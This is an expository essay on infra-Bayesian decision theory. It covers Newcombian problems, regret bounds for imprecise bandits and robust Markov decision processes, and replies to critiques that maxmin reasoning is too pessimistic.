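Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, also recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through two further problems that separate the infra-Bayesian agent from each of these theories.

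In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, both rival theories recommend refusing, because paying can only lose money. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the environment with a predicted payer carries a constant of 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 from the tails branch. Paying in that environment is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, and refusing in the environment with a predicted refuser is worth 0. The other two combinations lead to N, so the agent pays. Without the constant, paying would be worth −50 and the agent would refuse.

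In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Owners who pay therefore get the letter when the house is sound and lose $10,990 on average, while owners who refuse get it when the house is infested and lose $10,000 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is a sign that the house is sound. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as causal decision theory recommends.

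### Coins and empty boxes

The trick works only if policies don't randomise. Suppose N is 100 and the agent tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take. Whichever prediction Murphy chooses, the agent contradicts it half the time. The worst case is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, which is more than the 10 for taking one box, so the agent would toss the coin to get a reward that does not exist. Appel and Kosoy therefore considered only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise must consult a device in its environment, and its hypotheses must cover whether the predictor can read that device or has tampered with it.

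A second limit appears when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the large box when it is full, which earns 10. But Murphy can choose an environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one full. The large box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and never contradicts the prediction. If the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, its worst case is 1 whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn 10.

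Problems of this kind violate a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem violates it if some bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that have probability zero under the bad policy. In the transparent version, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full, so it never makes its one mistake. The opaque version, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail all meet the condition.

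A little noise in the predictor can fix the transparent version. Suppose the predictor fills the large box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. If Murphy chooses that prediction, an agent that takes only the large box when it is full will contradict it 1% of the time. An infinite N then deters Murphy, as does any finite N above 901, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N must exceed 10.

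### From a trick to a contradiction

In 2020, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* made the reward infinite, which covers more problems than giving the highest ordinary reward in every later round. The paper described the second option as cleaner and closer to learning theory. Appel had thought of the trick as a strange hack that happened to work, but later found that it follows from the most direct way of turning one kind of hypothesis into another. The first kind describes which histories can happen, including the agent's own acts. The second kind describes what would follow each act the agent might choose. Any history that is impossible under the first description gets the best possible value under the second.

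*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* does not use the reward. When an act contradicts the prediction, the model treats that branch as a logical contradiction and removes its probability. The agent minimises losses in this version, and the missing probability adds no loss. Murphy, who tries to maximise losses, therefore has the same reason as before to predict correctly.

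Without an infinite reward, noise works only if the problem is repeated. In the transparent version with payoffs of 10 and 1, the missing probability counts as the best payoff, 11. In a single round, the agent that takes only the full box has a worst case of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.10, the same as an agent that always takes both. Over two rounds its guarantee rises to about 1.20 a round, because one contradiction removes the whole history. From about 900 rounds on, even a single wrong prediction helps the agent more than it hurts, and the guarantee reaches the full 10 a round. For pseudocausal problems, the essay proves that the lowest worst-case loss in the repeated model approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem.

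One reader took the failure with transparent boxes as a sign that the theory focuses on the statistics of an environment and neglects what logically makes a policy succeed. Kosoy disagreed that the theory treats the environment as a black box, since its hypotheses reflect the structure of each problem. But she granted that the remark was partly true, because an agent's beliefs must take a form that it can learn.

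## What an infra-Bayesian agent can be guaranteed to learn, 2024 to 2026

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent to its plans but does not guarantee that the plans turn out well. Learning theorists test this with regret bounds, which limit the total reward a learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis at the start. Kosoy's 2024 thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proves such bounds for partial hypotheses when the learner faces the same choice in every round.

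### The robust bandit game

A robust bandit problem, which the thesis calls an imprecise bandit problem, has a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a known reward for each arm-outcome pair, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. The adversary first secretly picks the true hypothesis h* from the class. Each of the T rounds then has three steps.

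1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary, who has seen x and everything before it, picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution. The learner sees the outcome and collects the reward.

An arm's worst-case value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Write V* for the highest worst-case value of any arm under h*. Then

cumulative regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

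The benchmark V* is what an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis but could not foresee the adversary's choices.

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives a reward the adversary chooses between 0.2 and 0.9. The worst-case values are 0.5 and 0.2, so V* is 0.5. The table compares this benchmark with the best fixed arm in hindsight over 1,000 rounds.

| What the second arm pays | Arm the learner always plays | Regret against V* | Regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight |
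|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Second | 300 | 300 |
| 0.9 | First | 0 | 400 |
| 0.9 | Second | −400 | 0 |

Regret against V* can be negative when the adversary does not choose the worst case, because the learner can then earn more than any policy could guarantee. The best arm in hindsight is a stricter benchmark, because it earns at least as much as the arm with the highest worst-case value, which averages at least V* per round.

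Any bound on hindsight regret is therefore also a bound on regret against V*. As Kosoy and Pathak note, this reduces robust bandits with finitely many arms to ordinary adversarial bandits, which Exp3 can solve. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the Exp3 bound given earlier is about 312, even if the learner doesn't know either arm's range of payoffs. But the bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of arms, so it is useless for infinitely many arms.

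A learner with low regret against V* can still benefit when the adversary is milder than the worst case. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the regret bound holds for every true hypothesis in the class. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the second arm's reward is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the adversary stays in that range, the learner's average reward must approach at least 0.7. Without that hypothesis, the bound guarantees only 0.5.

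### Optimism between hypotheses, caution within them

Kosoy illustrates the case of infinitely many arms with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach through one intersection or to the cinema through another, and a third road crosses both routes. The residents' average total number of trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Each hypothesis fixes the residents' average total traffic and the average traffic on the third road, and leaves the split to the adversary.

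Suppose that each intersection has a 60-second cycle, that these two averages are 0.6 and 0.3 in some unit, and that the city wants to minimise total waiting time. The city then gets the best guarantee by showing the residents a red light for 30 seconds per cycle at both intersections. If the traffic on the third road were 0.15, the best red light would last 20 seconds. The city has to learn two numbers and never needs to predict the split. Standard adversarial bandit methods do not apply. With infinitely many arms, they need the reward to vary regularly with the arm, but drivers might all change their route once a red light exceeds some length.

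Kosoy's learning algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound".

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest V, the value its best arm guarantees, and select that arm.
3. Play the arm repeatedly and average the outcomes. Stop when the average is precise enough to make the confidence set much narrower in some direction.
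4. Discard every hypothesis that is too far from fitting the average, and return to step 2.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within each one. A game adapted from one of Kosoy's examples shows why this works. A machine displays a lemon, a cherry or a bell, and pays 1 for a bell. The distributions over the three symbols form a triangle. Under the true hypothesis, the adversary can choose only distributions on a straight line through the triangle's centre, where each symbol has probability 1/3. The learner can turn the line with a dial but doesn't know its starting angle. If the line is parallel to the side between lemon and cherry, a bell has probability 1/3 at every point on it. At any other angle, the adversary can make bells rarer, so V* is 1/3.

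The learner guesses the starting angle and turns the dial to the position that would be best if the guess were right. The adversary can't then keep the learner's earnings below V* for long without revealing that the guess was wrong. Suppose the symbols appear with frequencies of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The learner earns 0.13 less per round than V*, but it can now work out the true angle, because the true line must pass through both the centre and this point. If the adversary instead keeps the frequency of bells at 1/3, the learner may discover nothing about the angle, but its earnings don't fall below V*.

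In the general proof, Kosoy shows that each pass through the steps removes at least 13.5% of the volume of the confidence set's convex hull. Once the set is very thin in some direction, the learner can ignore that direction, which can happen at most once per dimension of the hypothesis space.

### What the bound depends on

The proof requires each hypothesis to restrict only the expected outcome, and to do so through linear equations. Up to logarithms and a smaller term, IUCB's regret against V* is then at most of order

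R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T / S.

| Quantity | What it measures | Must a bound depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z | The dimension of the space of hypotheses | Yes |
| D_W | The number of independent equations in each hypothesis | Unknown |
| S | The sine of the angle at which the allowed expected outcomes meet the edge of the outcome set | Yes |
| R | How sensitive the equations are, similar to a condition number in linear algebra | Yes |

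The number of arms does not appear in the regret bound. S matters because small errors have large effects when the allowed set barely touches the edge of the outcome set. If the outcomes form a disc of radius 1, a line 0.99 from the centre has a segment of half-length 0.14 inside the disc, and S is 0.14. Moving the line 0.01 towards the centre lengthens the segment by about 40%, while the same movement near the centre would hardly change it. If each hypothesis instead fixes some conditional probabilities in a sequence of events and leaves the others open, S is 1. Kosoy also constructs games in which regret must grow in proportion to T when R is about T^(3/2).

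Regret grows only as the logarithm of T if we also assume that, under every hypothesis, the highest expected reward of each inferior arm is below V by some fixed margin. The two-arm game does not meet this condition because its inferior arm can yield 0.9.

That game also breaks the rule about equations, since "between 0.2 and 0.9" is a pair of inequalities. Exp3 still handles two arms, but inequalities can make learning much slower when there are infinitely many. Kosoy describes a family of problems in which each hypothesis confines the outcome to the part of a D-dimensional ball on one side of a flat boundary. Regret must then grow at least roughly as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.5 for D = 5 and T^0.9 for D = 21. This restriction matters because people often know a limit on a quantity but not its average.

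### When the adversary hides part of the set

An adversary who always chose the centre of the triangle would never reveal the angle of the line, so learners in these games cannot count on discovering the true credal set. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the same difficulty in prediction without probabilities. Each hypothesis assigns a set of permitted labels to every context. The learner predicts a set of labels, and the adversary then reveals one permitted label. In Python code, for example, the context might be the text so far, and the permitted labels the symbols that can legally come next. After "2=" the only legal symbol is another "=", but after "2==" there are many.

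A prediction in context x is correct if

y ∈ P ⊆ h*(x).

A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out the label that appears, and underconfident if it includes a forbidden label. Underconfidence is harder to detect because the learner cannot tell whether a label that has not appeared is forbidden or the adversary has avoided it.

Kosoy's main theorem assumes that there are finitely many labels and that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis class. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner then stays below a constant, grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to T.

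In one of her examples, one unknown context permits only the label 1, and the others permit both 0 and 1. With 100 contexts, a learner that predicts "1 only" in each context until a 0 appears there makes at most 99 mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer. In ordinary online learning, a learner with 100 hypotheses need never make more than six mistakes, because it can choose its predictions so that each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

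With infinitely many contexts, the same strategy could make a mistake in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, a better strategy is to predict both labels until a context has produced 100 ones and no zeros, then predict "1 only" until a 0 appears there. This learner makes at most 100 mistakes in the special context. It makes at most one mistake in any other context, and only if that context occurs more than 100 times. Fewer than 100 contexts can occur that often, so the total stays below 200, which fits the √T pattern.

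### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy look for a test of learnability that applies to any class of partial hypotheses. They call a class learnable if some learner's regret against V* grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

Their test adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that give each act a single distribution. Suppose the learner has an estimate of how the environment behaves and chooses acts at random from a distribution p. Some hypotheses are so close to the estimate that these acts would barely distinguish them from it. The coefficient is the largest expected loss per round under any such hypothesis, when the learner has chosen p to make this loss as small as possible. "Close" means that the average squared Hellinger distance is at most ε². (The Hellinger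 distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.)

For partial hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy measure distance in one direction only. If the estimate gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.2 to 0.4, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero, because an adversary who obeyed the hypothesis could behave exactly as estimated. They also soften the cutoff, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts with half its weight. Their main theorem is

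regret ≤ 2T × coefficient at ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the learner's estimates, α limits how much they overestimate its rewards in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. Accurate estimates cannot overestimate rewards by much under ordinary hypotheses, but they can under partial ones. If the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the reward is actually 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis perfectly but is too high.

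Appel and Kosoy control both errors with a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, adding a pessimistic gambler who profits when the estimated reward is too high. For 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, and the last two terms of the bound add up to about 0.0074 per round.

The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power. The upper and lower bounds on the exact rate are far apart. When the coefficient is proportional to √ε, for example, they grow as T^0.75 and T^0.5 respectively. For the linear problems that IUCB solves, the method reduces the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from D_Z² to D_Z.

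### Learning in a reasonable time

These results limit how many rounds a learner needs but not how much computing it must do in each. Kosoy and Pathak give a learner for linear robust bandits that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time is at most a fixed power of T and the size of the problem's description. In their version, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a list of equations

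Cy + Bx + d = 0

that link the arm x to the expected outcome y. Regret against V* is of order √T up to logarithms. No learner can do much better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen so far, and scores each arm by

min over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λ × unfamiliarity of (x, y)].

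The second term penalizes the imagined opponent for choosing outcomes unlike those on record, much as Hansen and Sargent penalize their opponent for departing from a reference model. But here the penalty makes the learner more optimistic about arms it knows little about. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. When the average outcome has been unfamiliar enough for long enough, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it and scores the arms again.

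The ellipsoid grows only about log T times. Each period between enlargements adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ, so the total is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes both terms about √T, ignoring logarithms. An earlier version with periods of fixed length had regret of order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model to which they gave their notes.

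Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any dimension, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general convex polytope instead of a ball.
- The equations are trilinear, so they multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis together.

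In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Learning can also be hard when finding that arm is easy, as a constructed problem shows. The result for simplexes is the most awkward, because the distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex, as they did for the lemon, cherry and bell. A simplex of arms causes no difficulty, since the learner can run Exp3 on its corners.

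### Acts with lasting consequences

A bandit learner has the same arms available in every round, whatever it did before. Appel and Kosoy use robust Markov decision processes to model actions that change the learner's situation. Each action in each state has a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state, and the adversary picks a distribution from that set. For a household robot, the set might fix how objects move and leave people's behaviour open.

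Each episode of H steps counts as one round of a bandit problem, and each arm is a policy for the whole episode. With n states, k acts and a suitable limit on the reward per episode, regret against V* over T episodes is of order √(H²n³kT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

For each step and state, the learner needs only one recommended act and a lower bound on how good that act's results are, so it doesn't have to discover the whole process. Appel and Kosoy show that every process in their class has a simplified version of this form, and that low regret on the simplified version implies low regret on the original.

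Measuring regret against V* is essential here. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of these processes in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. V* avoids this problem, as a lock with a secret combination shows. If the hypothesis lets the adversary choose the combination, even an agent who knows the hypothesis can't be sure of opening the lock, so V* is low and the learner can match it without opening the lock.

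Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of order √T. A polynomial-time learner can do so if it can observe the adversary's acts, but they find that assumption unnatural for their purposes.

Episodes also avoid the problem of traps, which are acts whose damage the agent can never undo. A farmer who gets a new field every hundred seasons loses at most one field by sowing a crop that poisons the soil. If the farmer has only one field, there is only one episode, and the regret bound is larger than all the reward at stake.

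A better algorithm would not help. Suppose a farmer has a safe crop that yields 0.6 each season and a new crop that either yields 1 each season or ruins the soil for good. The class contains one hypothesis for each possibility, and the farmer cannot tell which is true until he sows the new crop. If he waits for a share s of the seasons before trying it, his regret against V* is 0.4s per season if the crop is good and about 0.6(1 − s) if it ruins the soil. Even if he picks s at random, the larger of the two expected regrets is at least 0.24 per season. Total regret therefore grows in proportion to T under one hypothesis or the other, so the class is not learnable.

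The farmer could replace the two hypotheses with a single partial one that leaves the effect of the new crop open. V* is then 0.6, and sowing the safe crop forever gives zero regret. This keeps the field safe, but only because the benchmark no longer includes the gain from a good new crop.

Positive results for a single unbroken run need an assumption that excludes traps, such as Ryabko and Hutter's condition that the agent can recover quickly from mistakes. An infra-Bayesian agent that keeps both hypotheses can still decide by weighing them with its prior. If it must choose one crop permanently, it sows the new one when the probability that the new crop is good is above 0.6. That probability has to come from the prior, because the only experiment that could correct it may destroy the field.

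## Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A farmer who always sows the safe crop never ruins the field, but gives up 0.4 every season if the new crop is good. Savage objected to sacrifices like this in 1951, when he called Wald's minimax rule ultra-pessimistic. Maxmin expected utility can be much less cautious than Wald's rule because it considers only the priors in a chosen set, but its modern critics argue that it is still cautious about the wrong things.

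### Soares's case against the rule

In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) argues against maxmin expected utility with a problem he calls the Game of Drawers. A player faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. Each box has two drawers, A and B, and the player has to pick a letter.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | $2 |
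| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | $10 |

If the player has no idea which box it is, the prior set contains every probability of Box 1 from 0 to 1. The lowest expected payoff is $3 for A and $2 for B, so a player who follows the rule picks A. That player loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, although B would have paid at least $2 for certain. Soares expects most people to choose B.

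People who adopt a worst-case rule probably want to be safe if things go badly. Here the rule protects them only against their uncertainty about the box. Under the rule, the gamble inside the drawer is an ordinary lottery, which they accept because its average payoff is one dollar higher. Soares concludes that the rule makes people too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and leaves them as reckless as any Bayesian about the rest.

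The rule can also lead an agent to turn down extremely good bets. Suppose the agent knows that one of two tennis players is far stronger, but not which one. The match is over, and a trusted friend has supplied a logical formula that is true if and only if one of the players, Anabel, won. The formula is too complicated to check quickly, but the right probability that she won must be either 0 or 1. If the prior set contains both, a bet on either player loses the whole stake in the worst case. Soares says that a maxmin agent would therefore refuse a bet at billion-to-one odds on the player of its choice.

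Soares's third complaint is that the rule stays equally pessimistic whatever the evidence. In an earlier essay, he argued that a Bayesian can make the same choices as a maxmin agent. One such Bayesian, "Paranoid Perry", is certain that nature will settle every ambiguous question against him, whatever he chooses and whatever he has seen. Soares thinks the rule is no more reasonable than Perry's belief. He would ask the maxmin agent, "Why ain't you rich?", because an ordinary Bayesian also plays defensively when there is evidence of an opponent but goes by the probabilities when there is none.

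### Caution in the utilities

Soares would put caution in the utilities instead of the decision rule. He imagines rolling a fair thousand-sided die. One option pays $100 whatever happens, and the other pays $101 unless the die shows 1, in which case he loses $898. The gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the certain $100 because the small chance of losing $898 matters more to him than the likely extra dollar. If the same numbers were utilities, they would already account for how bad the loss is, and he would gamble.

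This largely answers the Game of Drawers as well. For someone who has $10,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, drawer A is as bad as a certain loss of about $770 in either box. Drawer B is then better in both boxes, so maxmin and expected utility both favor it. If the entries in the table are already utilities, the 99% chance of a loss is not an argument against A, because the entries include how bad the loss is.

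The rule still has another fault. In utilities, A is better by 1 in Box 1 and worse by 5 in Box 2. The rule selects A anyway, because Box 1 is the worse box whichever drawer the player picks, so only the payoffs in Box 1 count. A Bayesian would choose A only if the probability of Box 1 were above 5/6. Savage found the same fault in maximin, using an example where following it meant giving up 99 in one state to gain 1 in another.

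But utilities cannot account for every kind of caution. Ellsberg's bets have only two prizes, $100 and nothing, so no adjustment to the utility of money can explain why people prefer the bets with known odds. Suspicion can be another reason for caution. A reader of Soares's essay imagined someone who flips a coin, looks at it and hides it. One can give heads a probability of 1/2 and still refuse to let this person choose which side to bet on. But Ellsberg's players could bet on either colour and still preferred the urn with the known mix, so suspicion could explain their preference only if they believed that whoever filled the other urn could foresee their choice.

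### Strokes, meteors and burnt energy

Readers of Appel and Kosoy's 2020 essays raised related objections to infra-Bayesianism. One pointed out that in the worst case he would die of a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he did not choose his policies by how well they did in that case. Another imagined playing a slot machine while a meteor might be about to crash through the ceiling. Tearful goodbyes would still be worth something if the meteor came, so a maximin agent might say them instead of playing.

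A third reader reasoned that Murphy needs resources to do harm and that a hidden, hostile superintelligence is always conceivable, so the agent might want to burn all the energy it could find before Murphy could use it. A fourth thought an agent that understood everything except one kind of particle would assume the particle was hostile, and might blow up the physics laboratory to be safe.

In the forum thread *Is Infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning*, a commenter finds Murphy more pessimistic than most people, who expect both good and bad luck in matters they can't control. The commenter compares Murphy to entropy, which usually makes things worse, but notes that some situations are worse than disorder. For example, a student who scores below 20% on a quiz with five options per question has done worse than random guessing would on average.

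The quiz is the easiest of these cases to answer. A student who rolls a die that Murphy cannot see has an expected score of 20% whatever the right answers are, so guessing at random is the best choice under the maxmin rule when the student knows nothing.

Another question in the same thread is whether an agent that doesn't know what people value would see no point in finding out, since Murphy would make sure the answer was bad. A small calculation suggests that the agent would still do better by asking. Suppose people want one of two things, providing the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1. Choosing without asking guarantees only 0, or an average of 1/2 if the agent flips a coin, while asking first guarantees 0.9.

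Kosoy told the reader who mentioned strokes that an infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and weighs the hypotheses by a prior. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. She wrote that the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She gave a similar answer about the laboratory, saying that the agent does not start out completely ignorant.

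### When a hypothesis drops out

Appel added that hypotheses under which nothing the agent does makes any difference have no effect on its choices. To see why, write V_B(π) for the worst-case expected utility of policy π under hypothesis B. As before, the agent scores π by averaging these values under its prior. Suppose that under one hypothesis, D, every policy has the same worst case c. Then D adds prior(D) × c to every score. This constant cancels when the agent compares two policies:

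score(π) − score(π′) = Σ prior(B) × [V_B(π) − V_B(π′)], summed over the hypotheses other than D.

The agent therefore ranks its policies as if it had ruled D out and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. This holds whether c is low, as with certain doom, or high, as with a meteor that brings everlasting bliss.

The reader who raised the meteor example replied that a meteor need not make every act equally bad, because saying goodbye would still have some value. Appel agreed that an agent with no view about the meteor would say goodbye. But an agent that gives the meteor hypothesis a small weight behaves differently, as some invented payoffs show. Under the first hypothesis there is no meteor, and under the second anything could happen.

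| Plan | No meteor (weight 0.95) | Worst case if anything can happen (weight 0.05) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 1 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Call one's parents, then play | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.956 |
| Say goodbye all day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

The agent calls its parents and then plays. This matches Appel's expectation that the meteor would matter only where it suggested something that took very little effort. If the agent put all its weight on the second hypothesis, it would spend the day saying goodbye.

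Appel answered the worry about energy in the same way. Under one hypothesis, with weight w, Murphy can do more harm the more energy there is. Under the other, with weight 1 − w, the world is normal. Acting normally is worth 0 under the hostile hypothesis and 1 under the normal one, while burning the energy is worth x and y respectively. The agent acts normally if

(1 − w)(1 − y) > wx.

The left side is the loss from burning in a normal world, and the right side is the gain from burning in a hostile one, each multiplied by the weight of its hypothesis.

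| Value of burning in a hostile world, x | Value of burning in a normal world, y | The agent burns energy if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

If burning energy would ruin an agent's prospects, the agent does it only if it is already fairly sure that the world is hostile. Appel thought a real agent would more likely act normally and start burning energy only if things began to go wrong.

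Infra-Bayesian payoffs run from 0 to 1, which prevents the extreme version of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss controls an agent's behaviour. If a hypothesis that nature is hostile has a weight of one in a million, no precaution against it can add more than a millionth to the agent's score. But this protection comes from the limit on payoffs, which a Bayesian could also adopt.

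When threats require different acts, the prior determines which one the agent obeys. Suppose there are many hypotheses, and each gives a reward of 1 for a different exact sequence of acts and 0 for any other. The score of a sequence is then the prior weight of the hypothesis that rewards it, so the agent follows the sequence whose hypothesis has the highest weight. Appel observed that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, does the same.

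### Odds that an ignorant agent accepts

The reply about priors also applies to Soares's billion-to-one bet. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and half to one that allows any result. The worst-case probability of heads is 1/2 under the first and 0 under the second, so for the mixture it is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

If the agent stakes 1 to win k on heads, its worst-case expected gain is k/4 − 3/4. This is positive when k is above 3, so the agent accepts any odds better than 3 to 1. If the fair-coin hypothesis has weight w, the worst-case probability of heads is w/2 and the agent requires odds better than (2 − w)/w to 1.

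| Weight on the fair coin | Worst-case probability of heads | The agent accepts odds above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 199 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

To refuse a billion to one, the agent would have to give the fair coin a weight below about two in a billion.

Soares's tennis bettor doesn't need a prior. He can choose which player to back, so he can decide by tossing a fair coin. He then wins with probability 1/2 whoever won the match, so under the maxmin rule he accepts any odds better than even. The objection works only if the bookmaker offers odds on one named player, or if the bettor isn't allowed to randomise.

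The agent's decision now depends mostly on its prior. With a weight of 0.5 on the fair coin, the agent accepts odds of 4 to 1, and with a weight of 0.3 it refuses them. Neither hypothesis determines which weight is right. A Bayesian can fairly ask why an agent that can weigh "the coin is fair" against "anything can happen" can't also give heads a probability. A defender can answer that the agent needs weights only to compare its hypotheses, and doesn't have to invent probabilities for whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

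Having several hypotheses also lets the agent become less cautious. Suppose it has the same equal weights and can make up to 1,000 bets on heads, each staking 1 to win 2. It would refuse a one-off bet at these odds.

| Policy | Average total if the coin is fair | Worst total if anything can happen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet | 500 | −1,000 | −250 |
| Bet, but stop if 20 behind | almost 500 | −20 | about 240 |

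The third policy is the best of these. With a fair coin, the agent falls 20 behind less than once in 10,000 runs, so it loses almost nothing by having the stopping rule. Soares's complaint that maxmin agents must play defensively forever therefore holds for an agent whose only hypothesis allows nature to do anything, but not for one that also takes seriously the hypothesis that nature is neutral.

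### What remains of the Game of Drawers

A prior over hypotheses can also change which drawer the agent chooses. Treat the entries as utilities, and suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that a fair coin selected the box and weight 1 − w to the hypothesis that puts no constraint on which box was selected. Drawer A then scores 4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w, and drawer B scores 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w. The agent chooses B if w is above 1/3.

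This only partly answers Soares. An agent that puts less weight on the fair coin still chooses A, and no weight makes the rule guard against the lottery inside the drawer. He also objects that the rule arbitrarily divides uncertainty into two kinds, since not knowing which box one faces and not knowing how a lottery will turn out are both gaps in knowledge. In infra-Bayesianism, the division follows from what the hypotheses leave open, so it is only as well founded as the choice of hypotheses.

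Minimax regret would choose drawer B without any prior. Drawer A has a regret of 0 in Box 1 and 5 in Box 2, while B has regrets of 1 and 0, so B has the smaller maximum regret. In the discussion of the 2020 essays, Kosoy called this rule tempting but claimed that it reduces to ordinary maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

The constants in a-measures can make this work for the drawers. Each box gets an a-measure that puts all its probability on that box, with a constant equal to 10 minus the box's highest payoff. The constant is 7 for Box 1 and 0 for Box 2.

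| | Box 1, plus 7 | Box 2, plus 0 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawer B | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Each entry is now 10 minus the regret, so maximizing the minimum entry is the same as minimizing the maximum regret, and the agent takes B. However, the constants depend on which drawers are available and what they pay, so the hypothesis no longer describes only the world. A third drawer could change the constants and reverse the choice between A and B, so Chernoff's objection to minimax regret applies here too.

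### Two experiments from 2026

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two slot-machine problems. In one, at every step an unknown mechanism chooses the probability that each of two arms pays 1. The probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4.

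Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent that was certain the first arm was better could lose up to 0.5 per step by pulling it, while the infra-Bayesian agent could lose at most 0.3. But they acknowledged that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, since its average probability is 0.6, against 0.5 for the first. The experiment therefore shows the danger of an overconfident prior but gives no reason to prefer a set of priors to a uniform prior.

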